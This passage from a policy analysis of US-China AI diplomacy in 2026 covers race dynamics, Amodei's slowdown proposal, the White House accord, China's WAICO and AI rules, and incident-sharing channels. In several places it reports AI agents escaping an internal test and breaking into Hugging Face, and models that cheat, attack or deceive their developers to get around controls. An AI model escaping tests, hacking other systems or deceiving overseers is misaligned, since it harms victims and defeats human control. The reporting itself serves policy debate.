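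The first game becomes the second if each country believes that racing is too dangerous even when it races alone and gets ahead. In this example, the added chance of catastrophe has to be above 2 per cent, because a lone racer gains 2 points over mutual restraint. Believing that competition makes both sides careless is not enough. If the danger arose only when both raced, each would still want to race while the other slowed, and each would wait for the other to give way. Amodei's reasons apply even to a country racing alone, since self-improving AI or a badly aligned swarm could come from one company with no rival close behind.

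The value of winning matters just as much, so two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about racing. Before the September summit Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The New Indian Express quotes Scott Bessent as saying "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. If racing alone were worth 26 points before the danger was counted, the added chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 20 per cent to make slowing down attractive.

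Both governments also have to hold this belief. If Washington thinks the second table is accurate and Beijing thinks the first is, China will race whatever the United States does, and the United States then does better by racing too.

The New Indian Express column describes a fuller model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which published a call for a pause in 2023. The model adds the size of one country's lead over the other and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. In one of its four outcomes, "Subversion", the leader pauses while the other country rushes to catch up. The column reports that this ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful. Evidence about real accidents is therefore valuable to a negotiator, and the columnist complains that Amodei gave only one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

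### Will rivals follow?

Nine days before the summit, the experts consulted for *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) did not expect a slowdown. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA thought that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on model safety, but that any agreement was "a long way" off because the two countries had not settled basic questions such as which models to test. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said China did not need American permission to speed up or slow down. He thought the leaders might discuss principles against the misuse of AI by non-state groups and a promise not to weaponise it. Altman was more hopeful, at least in public, and suggested that a deal on AI safety could win Trump and Xi the Nobel Peace Prize.

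Triolo and Chen were right about the slowdown, which both governments had already rejected. The September texts contain neither a limit on development nor the two measures Chen mentioned.

An agreement would also have to be worthwhile for the country that is behind, but Amodei's version keeps the United States in the lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The second table shows why. If mutual slowing were worth only 4 points to China because it froze the American lead, China would get 5 by racing alone and would have no reason to slow. Salib proposes that Washington threaten to "throttle" China unless it accepts a mutual deal.

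Amodei's language about China may make an agreement harder to reach. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, points out that in his September essay Amodei called China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" while hoping it would negotiate. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a criticism of an earlier Amodei essay, raises the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another and provoke similar steps in return.

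Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei's pacing plan starts with measures that need no promise from China, and that Amodei argues the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes the same case on the grounds that the United States has more compute. That post discusses Kimi K2, the predecessor of Moonshot's stronger K3, so it may overstate the current US lead.

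Grace (2026) questions in *An easy coordination problem?* whether coordination is as hard as people assume, since some of those apparently trapped in the race are powerful people who say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. That argument works better for companies than for countries. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all backed the September essay. But the companies also lack assurance about each other. OpenAI says it accepted a real competitive disadvantage in September by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

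OpenAI now publishes its perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure, but they are of limited use to a rival. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check figures calculated on OpenAI's private code. It is also unclear whether any measure could satisfy two hostile governments.

### Would a slowdown protect the firms now ahead?

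David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" has been applied to countries as well as companies. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong whom Forlini quotes, sees the September essay as an attempt to keep a "vanishing market lead" just as Chinese models were catching up. On companies, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that if rules are made for companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies will write them. He also objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it.

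Amodei's outline addresses part of this. It exempts smaller developers, lets US states pass stricter laws and leaves companies open to lawsuits even if they comply. The company with the best new model would lose the most from the waiting period, since its model would be the most useful for research. But the exemption doesn't fully address Sacks's point about fixed costs, because a start-up that grew into a frontier developer would have to meet all the requirements at once.

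Mowshowitz, who supports the plan, worries instead that the established companies could satisfy the rules without changing much. He thinks a company could game its risk reports, and says the labs have not yet given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. If he is right, the regulator's power to block a model matters more than the reporting duties.

Some critics favor a ban, which would leave the leading firms no protected market in the banned systems. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed permanently outlawing AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). But a US ban would not bind China, and Congress would have to define "too powerful".

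### What if the dangers do not arrive?

The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) argues that intelligence alone does not give anyone unlimited power. The Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80 per cent went to plants that made uranium and plutonium. Progress can also take more effort as it continues, and doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An AI that designed its own successor might run into similar bottlenecks.

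This is a good objection to the idea that self-improvement must lead quickly to an all-powerful machine, but a weaker one to Amodei's second reason. The column accepts that AI does best where feedback is quick and clear, as in coding. Breaking into computers is largely that kind of work, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without needing any factories.

Slowing down would also do harm if the danger was small. One example, raised in a discussion on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, is that an 18-month pause might delay cancer cures. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, replies that pacing development does not mean halting it, and that researchers would use the time to study models that already cheat and attack. The employees' letter is easier to defend, because little would be lost by building the tools if nobody ever needed them. A six-week delay is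 also worth accepting to guard against even a small chance of catastrophe. Justifying a delay of a year or more would take much stronger evidence that the danger is near.

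## The American case for keeping the lead and refusing global rules

Trump and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Amodei would use some of the lead to make models safer, while the Trump administration treats the lead itself as the main protection. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). By September he was warning that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026).

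People who want to keep the lead disagree about how to use it. The administration rejects any global regulator and deals with Beijing directly on a few narrow subjects. Others, including Amodei and Hassabis, want democracies to agree on standards under American leadership and then bargain with China.

### How a lead could make people safer

Washington cannot stop Chinese AI research, and if dangerous abilities are coming anyway, it matters where they appear first. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals. If an American company has it six months before anyone else, software makers have that time to repair the flaws. If a Chinese company builds it first and publishes the weights, attackers and defenders get the model on the same day. A company with a lead can also stop to fix a faulty model, which a company level with its rivals may not dare to do.

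Bessent said on CNBC on 20 November that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was "for our labs to continue at the frontier", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. In September he had told a House committee that it mattered "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

The incidents of 2026 do not fit this argument well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself. A supporter of the administration could answer that the leading country will have the first accidents but also learn from them first, and that American companies can give defenders better access to their models. The Treasury has started on part of this with Project Gold Eagle, which Bessent described to the committee as "a clearinghouse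 for everything that we learn about resiliency". But having the most advanced models does little to protect a hospital that cannot use them.

### What moved between September and November

On the morning of his September summit with Xi, Trump expected no moves towards AI guardrails, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Eight weeks later he told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that super intelligence was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", and that these needed careful management. In the same speech he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports.

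Trump seemed more open to safety rules when he talked about Xi. After the APEC summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. On 20 November he said that super intelligence "may be too super" and announced joint guardrails for "the two of us", according to KJZZ. China's foreign ministry also recorded that he called in Shenzhen for cooperation on super intelligence, but it described no mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

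The president now accepts, at least in words, that some rules on AI could be good and that he might make them with China. He still thinks no international body should make them, and he still applies a cost test that any serious limit on training would probably fail. He also still sees AI as a race with one winner, as he told reporters when he announced the guardrails.

The change may be smaller than it sounds. In September Trump denied that guardrails were coming while his officials were preparing an incident channel, which many people would call a guardrail. In November he promised guardrails without naming any. But he had new reasons to sound concerned. KJZZ notes that a growing number of US technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and that midterm voters in both parties had turned against unlimited growth in data centres.

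Bessent gives the fuller account of how racing and cooperating fit together. He told CNBC that they were "two very different" matters. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" but that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

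This works well for incident warnings. If Beijing calls to say that a runaway agent is not an attack, both countries are safer and neither has given up any capability. It works less well for exchanging testing methods, which Bessent also expects, because a good test for dangerous hacking ability can reveal what its designers have seen their own models do.

Bessent also said that keeping humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. A rule that requires waiting for a human decision takes away some of that advantage, so each side would have to believe that the other was following it too.

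### Standards among democracies first

Hassabis's proposed standards body and Amodei's plan for shared limits both start with countries that already trust one another. Courts and newspapers in those countries make it harder for a company to hide a broken promise. Democracies also make most of the equipment and advanced chips that frontier AI needs, so they could offer access to both to anyone who met their standards. Beijing might then prefer to join rather than face a bloc that had set the rules without it.

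One precedent is the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among the G7 governments to restrict exports of missile technology. China stayed outside, but in 1992 it promised to follow the group's guidelines in return for relief from American sanctions. The United States imposed new sanctions the next year, saying that China had sold missile equipment to Pakistan. The coalition got China to accept its rules but had trouble getting it to follow them.

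OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the US government is "particularly well positioned" to shape global governance because it has secret intelligence, expertise in defending against chemical and biological weapons, and secure computers that no company can replicate. Most allies would struggle to test a frontier model for weapons risks without US help.

The administration has built a coalition to secure supply chains and protect technology, rather than to set safety rules for AI. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text of the US-led supply-chain partnership, treats a reliable AI supply chain as indispensable to its members' economic security. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at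 APEC Meeting*. The partners include Britain, Japan and India, but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy. Members can help keep technology away from China without agreeing on how safe a model has to be.

Allies have their own reason to hesitate, since relying on American-led standards would also mean relying on American goodwill, and the June order against Anthropic's models showed how quickly Washington can cut foreigners off. The coalition could not bind Chinese developers, and its members' citizens could still download Chinese open-weight models. Beijing might also see the coalition as containment and become less willing to bargain. A coalition is more promising for writing good standards than for forcing China to follow them.

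### The accord in place of a law

At home, the administration offers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to:

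- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- a board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they find

In the Hugging Face breach, an internal team with the authority to stop a test might have responded to the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May. An auditor might have asked why agents could reach the package store at all. These controls are useful, and a law would probably require similar ones.

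But the company chooses and pays the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single way of testing, so good reports on two companies may not be comparable. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, but it adds no legal duty. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and the president's anger. That anger can be damaging, as Anthropic found in June, but it is hard to predict and depends on more than safety.

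On 3 December officials and the six companies set the first dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
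| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

All of these dates fall after Trump's planned meeting with Xi in Miami. Trump can tell Xi that American companies have promised to accept audits, but he will probably have few results to show. The missing test standard also matters for the talks, because Bessent wants to exchange best practices with China and the American companies have not yet agreed on theirs.

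An executive order signed on the same day as the accord required officials to propose a federal definition of SI within 60 days, by 28 November, Business Standard reports. A clear definition would help whoever has to decide what counts as an "SI incident".

### Is the lead real, and will it last?

Trump says that the United States leads "by a lot". Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own range of AI chips, according to The Straits Times. The lead in finished models looks much shorter, rarely more than a year even by Amodei's estimate. Some of that lead is also lost to copying. Bessent told the House committee that Chinese developers distil American models, "which is a polite scientific word for steal".

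A lead of a few months can still protect people if defenders use the time to repair software. It gives much less protection against losing control of AI, because nobody knows how to fix that problem in a few months. Making models safer also takes time, and a company that must never let a rival come closer has none to spare. The administration's argument is therefore strongest if the advantage in chips turns into a longer lead in models. So far, strong Chinese models have kept appearing despite American controls.

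### Would China keep its word?

Distrust of China explains much of the preference for narrow arrangements. In a 2015 agreement, for example, Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets. Security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a time, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing Beijing of breaking the promise. A secret training run could be harder to detect than a break-in, because it has no victim to report it.

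The same history suggests that China may keep a promise for a while, particularly when breaking it would have consequences. Beijing can also question whether Washington would keep its word. Trump scrapped Biden's order on AI safety, and a future president could abandon the joint guardrails just as easily.

The administration's best reply is that it chooses arrangements that would do little harm if China cheated. If Beijing failed to report an accident, the United States would be no worse off than before the channel existed. But if Beijing secretly broke a limit on training while American companies obeyed it, the United States could lose its lead. That difference is a good reason to begin with warnings, but it doesn't justify ruling out limits permanently, since both countries may find ways to check compliance.

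### Would rules slow the United States more?

Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). American companies that broke a global rule would face lawsuits and scrutiny from journalists and their own employees. A Chinese company protected by its government might quietly ignore the rule, in which case it would restrain the United States more than China.

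This is a serious objection to a global licensing agency, but a weaker one to American testing rules for a handful of large developers. China already regulates its AI companies at home. Accidents also cause delays, and OpenAI has paused training because of its own agents. The administration has also intervened in the industry. It issued the June order and may restrict where companies build, since Trump said on 20 November that he would not let them put data centres abroad. Trump seems to object less to government control of AI than to foreign control or rules that would limit his own freedom to act.

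He could reply that a president can withdraw a bad order in a day, while a treaty or a new agency may last for decades. That flexibility is valuable when the technology changes every few months, but it also makes planning harder for companies and gives Beijing less reason to rely on American promises.

Bessent also worries that the large labs could capture regulation, which he told the House committee "will stop innovation". He wants more open models instead, which would help smaller American companies compete. But many of the Chinese models he calls dangerous are open too, and an American open model would be just as hard to recall once released.

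### What the midterms changed

The Democratic gains take effect when the new Congress sits in January 2027. Trump can still veto a safety law, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats also disagree about how far such a law should go. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and wrote that this "can't wait until 2027", VOA reports. Many voters are more concerned about the data centres being built near them.

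A compromise might begin with the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could make the audits compulsory and let a federal agency read the reports. Trump would find that harder to dismiss as globalist, since he and the companies have already agreed to the substance by signing the accord. He can run an incident channel with Xi without a vote in Congress, but a formal treaty limiting AI would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

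## The Chinese case for development first and a leading role for the United Nations

Xi Jinping wants global rules on AI, provided that China helps to write them, whereas Trump objects to giving other countries that role. Xi has been offering other governments these terms since October 2023.

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing in October 2023, two weeks before Britain's summit at Bletchley Park. China used the initiative to argue that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system, and to oppose exclusive groups that hold others back. China also wanted people to keep control of AI, governments to test systems according to their risk, and UN members to discuss a new international institution. Most of Beijing's later proposals develop one of these points.

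### From an initiative to an organisation

China made its next proposals in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and diplomatic gathering in Shanghai. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) describes AI as "an international public good". Most of its 13 points are about spreading the technology through data centres, open-source software, shared data and training for poorer countries. On safety, China asked governments to assess risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Fudan University.

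Xi attended the conference in person for the first time in July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked other countries to keep AI open and under human control, protect cultural diversity and agree on a global framework by consensus. He wanted laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to manage the risks, but did not suggest slowing development. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He also urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* interprets this as a complaint mainly about American chip controls.

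Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, he added an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper. The cloud platform may matter more, because an open model is little use to a hospital that has no computers to run it on. But if Chinese companies ran the platform, its users would have a new dependence on them, since the companies could cut off cloud access in a way they could not with a downloaded model.

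WAICO has moved fastest. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The list from RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. It doesn't include any G7 member or India, which had joined the American-led Pax Silica in February. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

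Xinhua reported in Chinese that by 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, but that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still described the organisation as one China was setting up. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so the date may refer only to the decree.

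### How the parts fit together

Kenya is a founding member of WAICO. Suppose its health ministry wants AI to help doctors read scans. It could rent an American model, but the US government might cut off foreign users, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Or it could download a Chinese open-weight model, send its engineers on one of Xi's courses and run the model on its own computers, where nobody in Beijing could switch it off. Kenya would have its own reason to vote against any international rule that restricted open models. The right to develop that Xi promotes offers poorer countries something they want, and open models provide it cheaply. The countries that benefit are likely to side with China when governments write the rules.

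Human control is harder to reconcile with open models, because nobody can withdraw one that people are misusing. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai speech that Xi was not ready to give up open source despite such concerns. She thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She also says that training costs are pushing Chinese companies towards closed models they can charge for, which would weaken Xi's offer to countries like Kenya.

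WAICO is in tension with the demand that the UN should lead. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, describes it as independent of the UN system. Its members also gave it the job of promoting global governance, which overlaps with the UN's work. But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Beijing could argue that the UN will write the rules while WAICO provides training and technology, and Guo did say that WAICO would concentrate on practical help for developing countries. In Shanghai, however, Xi spoke only of the UN's "important role", a weaker phrase than the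 "main channel" his foreign ministry used in September.

China will probably have more influence in WAICO than at the UN, since it proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps its treaty. But WAICO cannot set rules for OpenAI or Anthropic unless the United States joins.

### How China governs AI at home

China has no comprehensive AI law. The government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, which will build on separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, according to The Free Press Journal.

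Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company generally has to assess its safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from incitement against the state to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of another set that it should answer. Under the standard, companies should also consider long-term dangers, such as AI that copies itself or helps to make biological weapons, but there is no pass mark for these. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

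China has detailed rules for what a chatbot may tell the public. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, wrote in the DigiChina forum that China puts only modest requirements on the underlying models.

The United States has no national register or federal licence for AI models. California has required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. The White House accord adds only voluntary promises.

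| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | National rules for particular uses of AI; a general law in preparation | State laws such as California's; a voluntary accord |
| Systems covered | Mainly services for the public, especially those that can influence opinion | In California, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Before release | Company tests the service and registers it | Company follows its own published safety plan |
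| Main concern | Forbidden or harmful content | Catastrophic harm |
| Who checks | The internet regulator | State officials, and auditors whom the companies hire |

These differences would make it hard for officials to agree on what counts as an "AI incident" for the new channel. Suppose a popular chatbot tells users that Taiwan is an independent country. In China the model has failed a safety test, and the regulator can order the company to fix it or suspend the service. In the United States the same answer is lawful speech. American officials could not treat it as an incident without helping Beijing to censor chatbots. If they insisted on leaving it out, Chinese officials would have to accept a definition that omits what their regulator watches most closely.

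In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into another firm. The incident channel most obviously needs to cover this kind of accident, but neither China nor the United States has a ready definition for it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI would not apply, because they exempt models that a company has not yet offered to the public. California's law covers a company's internal use of its models, but it counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. Its separate category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls might apply. Both countries also have laws against hacking, but these deal with the break-in and not with why the model did it.

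Beijing can offer a single national test and order every Chinese company to adopt whatever the two sides agree on, which could help the talks. American officials would need the companies' consent, a new law or an order from the president to do the same. In July the Chinese internet regulator published an initiative on governing AI agents around the world, with a section on "respecting diverse governance models". That is close to the American demand at the Security Council that each country should keep the power to make its own rules.

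### What Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars said about slowing down

Asked on 14 September about that month's calls for a slowdown, the foreign ministry's Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, and that all parties should promote AI's "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Taken literally, his words were an objection to the proposal's tone and its hostility towards China. He did not discuss whether companies should train models more slowly, so Beijing still has some room to consider a slowdown under another name.

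State newspapers went further. In an editorial the day before, Global Times had called Dario Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The accusation has some basis, since Amodei supports chip controls. A few days later, Global Times (2026) described the whole American debate as a "silent AI Cold War". By then Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", but the newspaper's experts saw his view and Amodei's as parts of one effort to hold China back. If calls to slow down and calls to speed up both count as containment, almost any American position on AI would too.

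Some articles in the state press depart from this line. China Daily's *Superintelligence development*, a February 2026 article, argued that it is "better to slow down a bit" and make AI safe than to chase quick success. It said the countries with the most advanced AI have a special duty to prevent reckless development. People's Daily's *China's blueprint for global AI governance*, from December 2025, attacked Pax Silica and American export controls but also warned of losing control to superintelligent systems. Chinese editors can evidently publish arguments for caution when they don't come from an American company that supports chip controls.

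Three senior Chinese scholars gave the most detailed answers, at a forum in Hong Kong days after Amodei and Sam Altman published their November essays. None was announcing government policy, although one of them, Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back the whole field over any single worry. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. That exception could be large, since it might well cover an AI that designs its own successor, and Amodei's proposed waiting period is aimed at much the same thing.

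Gong Ke, whose institute studies AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and asked for mandatory incident reporting. His comparison supports more regulation than he seemed to want, because aviation authorities must approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers and can ground it after a crash. Amodei wants a regulator with similar powers over frontier models.

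Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will break the limits they set for it. He also said that recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, but he preferred to focus on how models behave rather than on slowing their development. In April he had joined American and Chinese scholars on Capitol Hill to warn about existential risks from AI, at an event chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders (Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges*, 2026). Chinese experts can therefore oppose a slowdown and still take the dangers seriously.

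### Does Beijing want delay or advantage?

One suspicion is that Beijing promotes the UN because it works slowly. Xi wants a global framework "at an early date" but also wants it to rest on consensus, which would let any reluctant government delay it while Chinese developers catch up. Beijing can act quickly when it chooses. WAICO went from a proposal to a signed agreement in a year, and China ratified it within four months. The official talks with Washington have moved much more slowly, but both governments have to arrange those, and the public record doesn't show which one is responsible for the delay.

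China's reaction to Amodei's essay counts against the cruder suspicion that it talks about safety to slow the Americans down. Amodei was asking American companies to slow down, partly without waiting for China. A government that mainly wanted to hamper its rival could have welcomed that part of the essay and ignored the rest, but Chinese officials and newspapers attacked the essay instead. They seem to care more about keeping China free to develop AI than about hindering American development.

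There is better evidence that Beijing wants commercial and political advantage. Schaefer sees WAICO as a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology, though she doubts it will get far without a wider range of members. The China-BRICS AI centre, set up before Xi's New Delhi proposals, launched a committee of companies in July 2025. Its first publication was a guide to the global expansion of AI businesses, according to China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that China would keep its promises of equality if they conflicted with its political aims. Her example is Taiwan, which is building its own language model to avoid relying on Chinese ones, an effort Beijing is unlikely to welcome as a contribution to cultural diversity.

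The offer can still benefit the countries that accept it, and the United States also wants other countries to buy its AI. But China's pursuit of advantage becomes a problem for the safety talks if it makes Beijing refuse any limit on open models.

### Is the concern about safety sincere?

Chinese leaders have warned about loss of control repeatedly, and often unprompted. The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports that Li Qiang told a business conference in Dalian in June 2026 that the risks of losing control of technology were "increasingly prominent". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements going back several years. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, has an interest in finding such statements, but the quotations are real.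 China's envoy told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity needed the ability to "press the pause button" at critical moments. The employees of American AI companies asked for much the same in their letter three years later.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the Shanghai speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. Xi also distinguished risks inherent in AI from secondary ones, which may mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves. But Arcesati warns that "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to cybersecurity, a preference for Chinese technology or the Communist Party's control over information. In an article before the September summit, the head of the Ministry of State Security called for a system to manage AI risks, but he may have been thinking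 of spies and dissidents as much as runaway AI agents.

The evidence from institutions is weaker than the evidence from speeches. In February 2025 Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they describe as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models at home. Its well-connected leaders include Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Its existence shows that Beijing will discuss frontier risks outside the UN. The study dates from June 2025, when Chinese models were further from the frontier, so the association may have changed since.

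Lu thinks Beijing's attitude changed because Chinese models improved. While they lagged, officials could treat their dangers as distant. Now that they are close to the frontier, China has more to fear from them and also needs to look responsible to foreign customers. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and more speeches will not settle the question because officials would say the same things in either case.

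Rules that burden Chinese companies would be better evidence. Schaefer expects Beijing to require more testing of models' capabilities before release and to tighten limits on what companies may publish. The publication limits could have a second motive, since Arcesati notes that restricting foreign access to Chinese open models might reflect a fear of leaking know-how. The AI law now in preparation would be a clearer test. If it required companies to check unreleased models for dangerous hacking ability or signs of escaping control, and let a regulator block those that failed, it would be hard to explain as censorship or salesmanship. If it only extended the existing content rules, the sceptics would have the stronger case.

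## The case for small steps: warnings, shared tests and human control of weapons

Washington and Beijing have both rejected a slowdown, and they disagree about who should write global rules. But both still want to know whether an intrusion into a hospital or a power grid was an accident, and the specialists who favour small steps start with cases like this.

Supporters of small steps have low expectations. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, according to VOA. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favor "parallel" action rather than any bargaining, an idea they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country does what it would do anyway for its own safety and tells the other how. Neither can cheat,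 because neither has promised anything in exchange, but the arrangement also can't get either government to do more than it already wanted to.

Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian think tank, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US and Chinese governments need to make a habit of talking before an emergency arises. Kelly had already visited China in the spring with two other American specialists to discuss loss of control over AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) say they returned convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue, even on that subject.

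### An incident channel, step by step

Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told VOA that the work has to begin inside each country. Both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, because neither can warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about. Some reporting rules already exist.

| Rule | Who must report | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
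| China's cyber incident rules, in force since November 2025 | The operator of the affected network | Serious damage or data loss | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |
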